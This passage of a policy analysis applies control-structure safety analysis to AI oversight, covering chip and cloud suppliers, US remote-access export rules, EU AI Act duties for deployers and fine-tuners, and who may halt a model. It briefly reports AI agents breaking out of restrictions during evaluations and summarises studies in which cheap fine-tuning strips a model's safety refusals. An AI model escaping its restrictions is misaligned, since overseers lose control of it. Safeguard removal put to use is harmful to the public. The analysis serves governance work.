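Kroll and colleagues value STAMP because it brings regulation, as well as management and organisational context, into the engineering analysis. Their evidence comes mainly from past disasters. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on the 737 MAX-8. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence of safety, although the 737 version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. An analyst who drew the boundary around Boeing alone could study the suppressed safety work, but not what the regulator should have checked for itself.

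Kroll and colleagues also consider when a company will control itself. Large technology platforms keep their services running through site reliability engineering, in which leaders agree in advance how much failure to tolerate and delay new features once a service exceeds it. Kroll and colleagues credit its success mainly to a campaign inside companies that got leaders to commit to a long-term reputation for reliability over short-term pressure to ship products. A firm can bind itself like this when it has a longer-term business interest in doing so. Kroll and colleagues conclude that the constraint has to come from outside when safety conflicts with both the firm's short-term and long-term interests.

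By that argument, the requirements a developer-only analysis produces differ in how much reason the developer has to meet them. A developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from taking its AI models, but much less reason to give someone the power to halt a profitable one. The second requirement may not be put into practice unless an outsider enforces it.

The history of car safety also shows the danger of letting an industry define the problem. Kroll and colleagues recount Ralph Nader's criticism, in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), of the car industry's formula of "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". Engineering meant road design, while education and enforcement were about drivers, so the formula covered only things that carmakers did not control. A developer-only boundary avoids that mistake because it includes the maker. But Nader also insisted on counting losses that the industry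 had dismissed, such as harm to pedestrians. An analysis that lists only the company's losses repeats that omission.

This evidence doesn't show how much a wider boundary would improve an analysis. Kroll and colleagues did not compare narrow and wide analyses of the same system, and disasters are a biased sample because they leave out cases where a company's internal controls were enough. Kroll and colleagues also caution that an analysis is valid only within its frame, and that adding detail inside the frame makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. For example, a developer could fill every gap in the 21 rows, and its system could still be unsafe because it depends on a regulator that never reads the developer's reports.

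In Carlucci and colleagues' control structure, the regulator only receives information. If an analyst added it as a controller, the 24-hour incident report would become feedback, and the analyst would next need to find out who reads it, whether that person can order a pause, and how long the order would take. Carlucci and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that regulators consider requiring regular figures on how well a developer's controls are working, with summaries for the public and full data for a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. But they did not apply STPA to the regulator or the auditor, so they did not work out what would happen if an audit came late or the auditor misunderstood the data.

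A developer that owns the oversight model can keep the boundary at the company's edge, provided that it includes top management in the model, counts losses to the public and records what it expects regulators to do. A legislature or regulator should not use the same boundary, because it would leave itself out of the analysis and its own late or missing decisions could not be listed as unsafe control actions.

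## Chipmakers and cloud providers as controllers

A boundary around the developer leaves out the companies that sell it chips and rent it data centres. They are among the very few parties that can stop a developer's work without its cooperation. Policy researchers recognised this early, and the US government has since given suppliers duties that legally make them controllers, at least for some customers.

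### The original case for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for governing AI through computing power, or compute. Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, while compute comes from physical chips. Frontier training needs thousands of these chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are also easy to count, and whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Very few companies can make the best chips, and even TSMC, one of those few, depended on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

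Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use compute to see who was building what, to steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules by denying compute to anyone who broke them. They also warned that this could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers secure the AI models in their data centres, keep records, verify what customers tell them and act against customers who break the rules. A provider's billing records already show who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. The provider can use these records to estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code or data.

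The US rules now in force have the narrower purpose of keeping computing power away from rival states, above all China. They don't restrict an American developer that trains a dangerous AI model in Texas. The same suppliers would have to enforce any limits on domestic developers, so the current rules are good evidence of how well suppliers can act as controllers. But an analyst modeling oversight of all frontier AI can't assume that suppliers have similar duties regarding American customers.

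### Two suppliers and two control loops

A chipmaker acts as a controller mainly when it sells chips, while a cloud provider keeps its chips and can act at any time.

| | Chipmaker | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | Sell or refuse, set conditions, inspect after delivery, withhold later orders | Check customers, limit how many chips they rent, suspend or end service |
| Feedback | Orders, resale reports from distributors, inspections, location signals | Billing records, chip hours, power use, network traffic |
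| What its process model must represent | Where each chip is, who owns it and who rents it | Who the customer is, who owns the customer and what it is computing |
| Delays | Months from order to delivery, and possibly longer before a diversion comes to light | Very short for switching off, much longer for noticing a problem and deciding what to do |

The chipmaker's process model goes out of date easily. Suppose a distributor truthfully reports that a server went to a data centre in Singapore. If somebody ships the server elsewhere a month later, the chipmaker will keep believing it is in Singapore until an inspector visits or the chip reports its location.

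*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect something like this has happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in total, as AIAIAI.FYI reported in *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is roughly the power a million H100 chips would draw, counting their servers and cooling. This is one firm's estimate, and smugglers publish no figures to check it against. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, chipmakers would have lost track of a very large amount of hardware.

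### Hazards that appear with suppliers inside

Once suppliers are inside the boundary, the analyst can list hazards that a developer-only model has no place for:

- Advanced chips are in the hands of someone the rules exclude, and no supplier knows it.
- Someone is training an AI model large enough to need oversight, and neither the cloud provider nor any authority is aware of it.
- People depend on an AI service whose computing power a supplier has cut off by mistake.

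The last of these is easy to miss, because cutting off the power sounds like the safe option. STPA lists four kinds of unsafe control action, and each can apply to suspending service. A provider might leave service running while a customer's AI agents break into other companies' computers. It might suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong, so that a hospital using the customer's AI model loses it during a working day. It might act only after the developer has copied the weights to another data centre, too late for suspension to stop anything. Or it might restore service before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

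Cutting off only some of a developer's chips can also be dangerous. A developer that suddenly loses a third of its chips may choose to keep serving paying customers and stop monitoring its AI models. A sensible requirement would be that monitoring is shut down last. The provider can't ensure this alone, because it doesn't know which chips run the monitoring unless the developer tells it.

Suspending faster prevents the first error but makes the second more likely. Providers can reduce this conflict by taking smaller steps first, such as freezing one group of chips or blocking that group's internet access while staff investigate. They also need to know in advance who can order a full suspension and who can lift it.

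### Renting a chip becomes an export

Until November 2026, US export law had its own boundary, which made one of these hazards hard to see. The law covered moving a chip to another country but generally not using the chip from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

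In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that sellers need a licence to supply chips to any firm with a Chinese parent company, wherever the firm is (Quartz, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy advanced chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre. The Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

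The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is a list of countries under US arms embargoes and includes China. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

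If a data centre starts serving such customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence even if it took no part in the purchase. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this shipping requirement if the necessary reports are filed.

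#### How much computing power counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's theoretical top speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes results at different lengths comparable. If those results differ, the highest one counts.

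An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold of 12 million is therefore roughly 760 H100s. For the B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, it is about 330 chips. If INF Tech's chips were about as fast as the B200, its rental was around seven times the threshold.

Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX leases to Anthropic, holds nearly 300 times as many chips as the 760-H100 threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for training, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which California's SB 53 treats an AI model as a frontier model. They would reach 10²⁵ operations, where the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in about 13 months. The chip threshold is therefore low enough to catch any serious attempt at frontier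 training in one place. But it limits the rate of computation rather than the total, so a patient customer can stay below it and still train a fairly large model.

#### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which in effect makes its process model part of the law. That would normally give suppliers a reason not to look too closely. Under US export law, however, knowledge includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable, and it is inferred when someone wilfully avoids the facts. The new rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

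Customers might split their orders among suppliers. Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as one. An operator can add up its own linked sites. But if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, no supplier's process model includes all 7,000, and only an authority that receives reports from all ten could notice the total. Training one large AI model on such scattered chips would be hard, but the customer could use them to run a finished model or do many smaller experiments.

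The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it didn't write. An oversight model should show who wrote the rule, because the officials who process licence applications will be the first to learn where it fails, and that information has to reach the people who can rewrite it.

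Suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. This suggests that the control action reaches its target, although some of the delayed business may go ahead once licences arrive.

### Checking customers and locating chips

In January 2026 the bureau had tried another way of controlling remote use. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China, and began deciding case by case, with conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported. The company that receives them must check its customers rigorously to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and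 the applicant must list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Tom's Hardware reported that the policy also forbids passing an AI model's weights to undisclosed users.

These conditions make a data centre in China responsible for applying American restrictions to its mostly Chinese customers. The data centre can best see who is using the chips, but it has little reason to report anything that would lose it business, and the American exporter who signs the application can hardly check what it reports. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications using whatever methods it finds appropriate. How well the conditions work depends on those methods, because without them the feedback comes only from the party being controlled.

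Nvidia announced its own measures on 30 November. It will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for the bureau's audits. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It is creating a national security intelligence team and the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board.

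Location reports from chips would fix the weakest part of the chipmaker's control loop. But Fleet Intelligence so far covers just over 100,000 chips, less than half the number in Colossus 1. The requirement also applies to only one kind of buyer, so a smuggler can avoid it by setting up a company of another kind.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted to unauthorized places. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves could all meet this requirement. The last option is the strictest. In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels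 faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions with him, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

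Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is the only evidence of what Nvidia's staff said. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes it hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible in general. The bill's wording also weakens the objection, since the version that a House committee passed in March requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A tool that tells an honest data centre where its chips are has not been shown to work when a chip's owner is trying to defeat it, which is the more serious doubt about tracking.

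Rehman, who has no legal background, raises two other problems. The Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of signals, but the bill calls these inspections "periodic", so a company could have time to move anything incriminating before inspectors arrive. Random inspections would be better. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and chips sold in the meantime could leave without any such mechanism.

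The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three bills, and that the text should appear within days. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In a control structure, the act would move the decision on these sales from the Commerce Department to Congress, which would make it in advance.

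None of this is law yet. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, to bring cloud computing under export controls. The November rule does much of what the act would do without a new statute, but Nvidia supports giving it explicit authority in law. That would help because a company challenging the rule in court could quote the bureau's own 2009 opinion.

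### Suppliers see quantity but not purpose

All these measures help suppliers learn where chips are and who uses them, but they reveal much less about what the chips are doing. A thousand chips might be training a new AI model, answering customers' questions with an old one or predicting the weather. Power use and network traffic give some clues, because training tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, but a customer who wants to hide a training run can disguise these patterns.

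The November rule has this problem because of one of its exemptions. It does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what online shops and social media show their users. The same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, so a data centre that serves a large Chinese shopping company has to judge its customer's purpose, which is what it can least easily learn from its records.

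Purpose matters even more for safety in general. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions in the summer of 2026, they were running on computing power that OpenAI was entitled to use, in evaluations it had chosen to run. A cloud provider's billing records would probably have looked much the same as in any other month. Export controls can work reasonably well with information about identity and quantity, because they mainly govern who gets the chips, but detecting a dangerous AI model takes information from inside the developer.

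Suppliers can still check what a developer reports. If a law required developers to declare large training runs, a provider could compare each declaration with the chip hours it had sold. If a customer had used 50 million chip hours and declared 10 million, the provider could notice the gap without knowing what the run was for. This job would be narrower than deciding which AI models are safe, and providers are equipped to do it. A developer with its own data centres would escape the check, so a regulator would need to inspect those sites separately.

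### Suppliers with a stake in the outcome

Cloud providers also have reasons not to use their control. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI. A provider that suspended such a customer would lose revenue and damage its own investment. When Google or SpaceX trains its own AI models, the supplier and the customer are the same company.

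The opposite danger arises when a supplier competes with its customer. If SpaceX stopped supplying Anthropic on the grounds that Claude was harming humanity, Grok would gain customers whether or not the accusation was true. Outsiders, and perhaps SpaceX's own managers, would find it hard to tell whether the decision was made for safety or commercial reasons.

Kroll and colleagues' argument for constraints from outside the firm applies to both cases. Nvidia's new compliance officer will report to the company's own chief executive and board. That may be enough for export rules that carry legal penalties, but it would be weak protection where no law applies. Lawmakers could require cloud providers to give a regulator any evidence of serious harm and let the regulator decide on suspensions. The provider could then use its access to the chips to act quickly on the decision, and its financial interest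 would matter less. The regulator would need staff on duty who could decide within hours.

### Huawei and the limits of the lever

Refusing to sell gives American suppliers control only over customers who can't buy elsewhere. In China, the main alternative is Huawei, and no American company can block or inspect the Ascend chips it supplies to Chinese data centres.

Huawei's capacity is still small. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that the company's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing for the same electricity. A comparison of two sites can't measure a whole country's capacity, but it suggests that Chinese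 developers would rather have Nvidia's chips, which is why refusing to sell them has an effect.

That effect may shrink. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running an AI model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia at the frontier. But serving this traffic gives Huawei paying customers and practical experience, and each new American restriction adds to both.

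The restrictions may also change where training happens. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If so, the November rule would slow training but also move it where American suppliers can't observe it. An analyst who counts only the chips denied to Chinese developers would judge the rule a success and miss this loss of feedback.

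### Which oversight models should include suppliers

An oversight model for Congress should include Nvidia and the American cloud providers, because Congress can bind them. Their control over developers is crude, since they can only supply more or less computing power. They get fairly good feedback on how much computing power developers use, but poor feedback on what it is used for. Cloud providers can act quickly once they know of a problem, while a chipmaker's refusal to supply chips affects training that would have happened months later. The model should also include foreign data centres full of American chips, because the November rule gives their owners duties that apply wherever the chips are. Huawei should remain outside the system boundary, as part of the environment.

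The EU can bind cloud providers that operate in Europe, but it has much less influence over where Nvidia sells its chips. A small state with no leverage over either should place all of these companies outside its system boundary and prepare to lose the computing power its public services depend on, perhaps because of a decision in Washington.

As a model owner, Anthropic cannot decide how SpaceX judges harm to humanity, so it should treat a cut-off as a disturbance (an outside influence that its actions do not change) and keep enough capacity elsewhere to run its monitoring. Congress could turn the right Musk announced into a proper control action by specifying what evidence justifies a cut-off, who decides, and how much warning hospitals and other users receive.

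## Downstream deployers and people who fine-tune open-weight models

Unlike chip and cloud suppliers, organisations that deploy an AI model know what it is used for, because they choose the use. A hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patients' notes decides which notes the model reads, which doctor checks the summary and what happens when the summary is wrong. Whether the hospital belongs inside an oversight model depends largely on where the AI model runs and who has altered it.

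### What remains of the developer's control

If the hospital sends its requests over the internet to an AI model on the developer's servers, two control loops overlap. The hospital controls its own use, since its staff write the instructions, read the summaries and discard the bad ones. The developer, which controls the model itself, sees the requests as far as the contract and privacy law allow, and can tighten a safeguard or close the hospital's account the same day.

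A hospital that doesn't want patients' data to leave the building may instead download open weights and run the AI model on its own machines. This strengthens the hospital's control loop, because it now holds all the logs and nobody can change the model without its knowledge. The developer, however, loses its feedback and its means of acting. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the hospital's copy keeps the flaw until someone installs the new one.

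Suppose a small software company downloads the same weights, trains them further on medical notes and publishes the new weights online. The company is a controller while it chooses the data, tests the result and decides whether to publish. Afterwards, it has no more control over other people's copies than the original developer has. A clinic that downloads the altered model may also be relying on the original developer's safety tests, which covered a different set of weights.

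| Link to the original developer | Hosted AI model | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuned weights passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the AI model off | Works | Gone | Gone |
| Seeing how people use it | Works, within the contract | Gone | Gone |
| Correcting a flaw | Works at once | Works if the deployer installs the update | Works if the fine-tuner repeats its training on the new version |
| Documentation | Matches the AI model | Matches the version downloaded | Unreliable wherever the fine-tuner changed something |
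| Incident reports | Partly automatic | Only if the deployer writes in | Unlikely, as users may not know where the weights came from |
| Enforcing terms of use | Closing the account | Going to court | Going to court, if the developer can find the person |

Fine-tuning through a developer's own service keeps more of these links. The customer supplies the training data, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can inspect the data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

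### What EU law asks of deployers

Of the laws discussed so far, the EU's AI Act goes furthest in giving these parties separate duties. Under the Act, a provider is a party that develops an AI model or AI system and supplies it under its own name. An AI system here means a product built around one or more AI models. SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use.

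Most of a deployer's duties apply when the AI system is high-risk, a category that covers safety components of regulated products and listed uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, though a hospital using a hosted system may control few of them.

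These duties give the deployer nearly everything a controller needs, but they don't guarantee that a particular person will use it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention, and where problems should be escalated.

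There are two reasons not to draw these duties as working controls yet. First, the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. Second, a retailer whose AI agent writes software would usually have no duties under Article 26, even though a coding agent with too many permissions is one of the main hazards in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis.

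### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's heavier duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out these rules as amended in July 2026.

A company can change an AI system's purpose without doing any technical work on the model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company's status is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources starts using it to compare candidates. Schnurr worries that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many deployers into providers.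 The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

AI agents make this harder still. If a vendor adds planning and tool use to the assistant, the assistant may start doing high-risk work that nobody at the company chose to give it. Schnurr points out that the rule assumes somebody deliberately chooses the purpose.

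When a deployer becomes the provider, the Act requires the first provider to supply documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access for testing. This restores some of the links in the table, but the first provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the AI model inside it. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a firm that builds a recruiting tool on downloaded weights would need an agreement with a developer that may not know the firm exists.

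The law is unsettled even for organisations that run downloaded weights without changing them. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) says that a company offering such a model to its own employees should generally also count as a provider. That is plausible for the system the company has assembled, but it doesn't make the company the provider of the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes much of this confusion to the Act's lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

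#### The one-third rule

Separate rules govern people who change a general-purpose AI model itself. The Act doesn't specify when they become its provider, so the European Commission (2025) gave its own interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the AI model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is:

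computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train an AI model, the threshold for a company that fine-tunes it to become a provider is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²³ operations uses 1% of the threshold and does not become a provider. The 760 H100s of the US export rule would need about 13 months to reach the threshold but could finish that fine-tuning in about four days.

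The Commission made the threshold relative because a fixed limit would cover even small changes to large AI models, which take more computing to train on the same amount of new data. The 2025 draft used a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The company in the example would have exceeded that limit about 33 times over. The final version raised the threshold for this model more than 3,000-fold.

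If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission applies a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose AI models. The same 10²³ FLOP fine-tune would be far below the first threshold but about three times the second. A modifier could therefore become a provider by fine-tuning a weaker model whose developer kept its training compute secret.

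A modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. When a model is fine-tuned through a developer's service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. This works well for hosted models because it tends to leave responsibility with the party that can still withdraw the model.

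The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The one-third figure is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. The Commission expected few modifiers to meet the criterion in 2025, but expected the number to grow as modifiers used more computing power.

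### Does computing power track danger?

The computing power a modifier uses is a fairly good measure of how much they could have added to an AI model's abilities, but a very poor measure of how much they could have weakened its safeguards.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning small open-weight models on ten harmful examples. Attempts to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B then succeeded between 72% and 79% of the time, and a larger Qwen model lost its safeguards in much the same way. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals, which could help the medical software company described earlier but would not stop someone who wants to remove them.

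The result fits earlier work on larger AI models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. If that money rents an H100 for 100 hours, it buys about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Meta needed roughly 8 × 10²³ to train the original, by the usual estimate from its size and training data, so the one-third threshold would be around 2,000 times what the fine-tuners used. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards, so a careful company could weaken them by accident.

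Fine-tuning can remove the protections of hosted models too. Zhan and colleagues did this to a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. But a developer that notices this can still delete the altered version.

These experiments measure whether an AI model refuses requests, not whether it can do serious damage. Removing the safeguards from a weak model may only produce bad advice that anyone could find elsewhere. The danger comes from cheaply modifying a very capable model. Such a model is expensive to train, so the one-third threshold is correspondingly high.

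A model trained with little compute can also have dangerous abilities in a specialised field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the abilities of ESM3, a protein-design model, would justify the Commission in designating it as a systemic risk, even though its developer used about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or using more compute when the model answers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has verified whether such thresholds separate high-risk models from the rest.

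A threshold is still useful to a regulator with few staff, because companies can calculate in advance whether they will cross it. The guidelines could also cover modifications below the threshold, since their underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from a frontier AI model would seem to meet that test regardless of how much computing it takes. The Commission's FAQ is narrower and treats modifiers as providers only when they use more than a third of the original computing. The Commission could close this gap by requiring companies that publish modified versions of the most capable AI models to repeat a short set of safety tests, however little computing they used.

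### Who should have the final say

The table shows who can stop an AI model, but people disagree about who should. Some think the developer should make the final decision, because it tests the model first and may be the only party that can recognise a dangerous capability before it spreads. Others think the deployer should, because it knows the setting and is accountable for what happens there.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, defends the deployer's authority. In one example, an AI agent is about to change a company's payment software. The developer sees a command, but the company knows whether the change is routine, whether anyone can reverse it and whose approval it needs. Wang warns that leaving such decisions to the developer creates "authority without consequence".

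Wang, who works at Ond Holdings in Toronto, recommends a design in which each important action by an AI agent carries a record of its approval and outcome. Wang acknowledges that closeness to this design could bias the paper. The bias shows in the scoring, where deployers rank ahead on five of six criteria. One of the five is whether governance keeps working across different vendors' software, which the recommended design is built to achieve.

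Better support comes from sources with no stake in that design. Article 26 requires a deployer to put people with real authority in charge of oversight, but lets the deployer organise their work. The Commission's guidelines accept that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change an AI model's systemic risk. Schnurr's cases about job applicants also depend on facts that only the employer has. This evidence supports giving deployers authority over particular uses, but not letting them overrule a developer that has found a dangerous capability, which Wang doesn't argue for either. In Wang's final scheme, developers and others upstream decide whether to release a capability, deployers decide whether a particular action goes ahead, and both must agree when both kinds of risk are serious.

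This division works for ordinary business decisions. A company that lets an agent damage its own payment system bears much of the harm, which is a reason to trust its judgement. But if the agent breaks into a stranger's network, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, so that reason no longer holds. The developer may not bear the consequences either, which leaves a role for a regulator. Wang's contrast between two private parties tends to obscure that role.

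Deployers also need information to use their authority well. Wang cites a Stanford index of developers' transparency, on which the average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, as a reason not to concentrate power in developers. This decline in transparency also makes deployers worse controllers, because they get less of the information they need to keep their process models accurate.

When a hospital uses a hosted AI model, the hospital can reject a summary the model writes, and the developer can suspend the service. These two vetoes conflict mainly when one party wants to continue and the other wants to stop, for example if the developer withdraws a model the hospital has come to depend on. Their contract should settle how much warning the hospital gets and which emergencies let the developer act without it. If the deployer instead downloads the weights, it has the only veto, whether or not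 it is fit to hold it, because the developer gave up its own by publishing them.

### Leaving deployers out and putting everyone in

An analyst who leaves deployers out misses the hazards that arise when separate products work together. Schnurr imagines a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that rating to advise on anaesthesia, the third uses it to decide how bad a patient's measurements must get before it alerts the ward, and the fourth helps staff decide whom to discharge. The first vendor then recalibrates its risk ratings, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. But the third system's settings were based on the old ratings, so it may now alert the ward too late, even though nobody has changed it.

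Each vendor could thoroughly analyze its own system and still miss this. Schnurr thinks the update would probably not count as a substantial modification if the vendor had planned for it, so it would not trigger a new legal assessment. Only the hospital can see all four systems. If the boundary includes the hospital, the analyst can require vendors to announce recalibrations in advance and the hospital to retest the whole chain before accepting one.

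Leaving fine-tuners out of the control structure causes a similar problem. The original developer's tests cover an AI model with safeguards, but the public may be using a version without them, and the control structure would have no place to record that difference.

The opposite mistake is to draw a box for everyone who downloads the weights and assign each of them a duty to keep the safeguards working. The diagram then looks complete because every hazard has a controller, but thousands of those controllers are anonymous, and some downloaded the model to remove its safeguards. Nobody can check whether they do their duty. A legislature reading the diagram could conclude that the risk is under control and spend its effort elsewhere.

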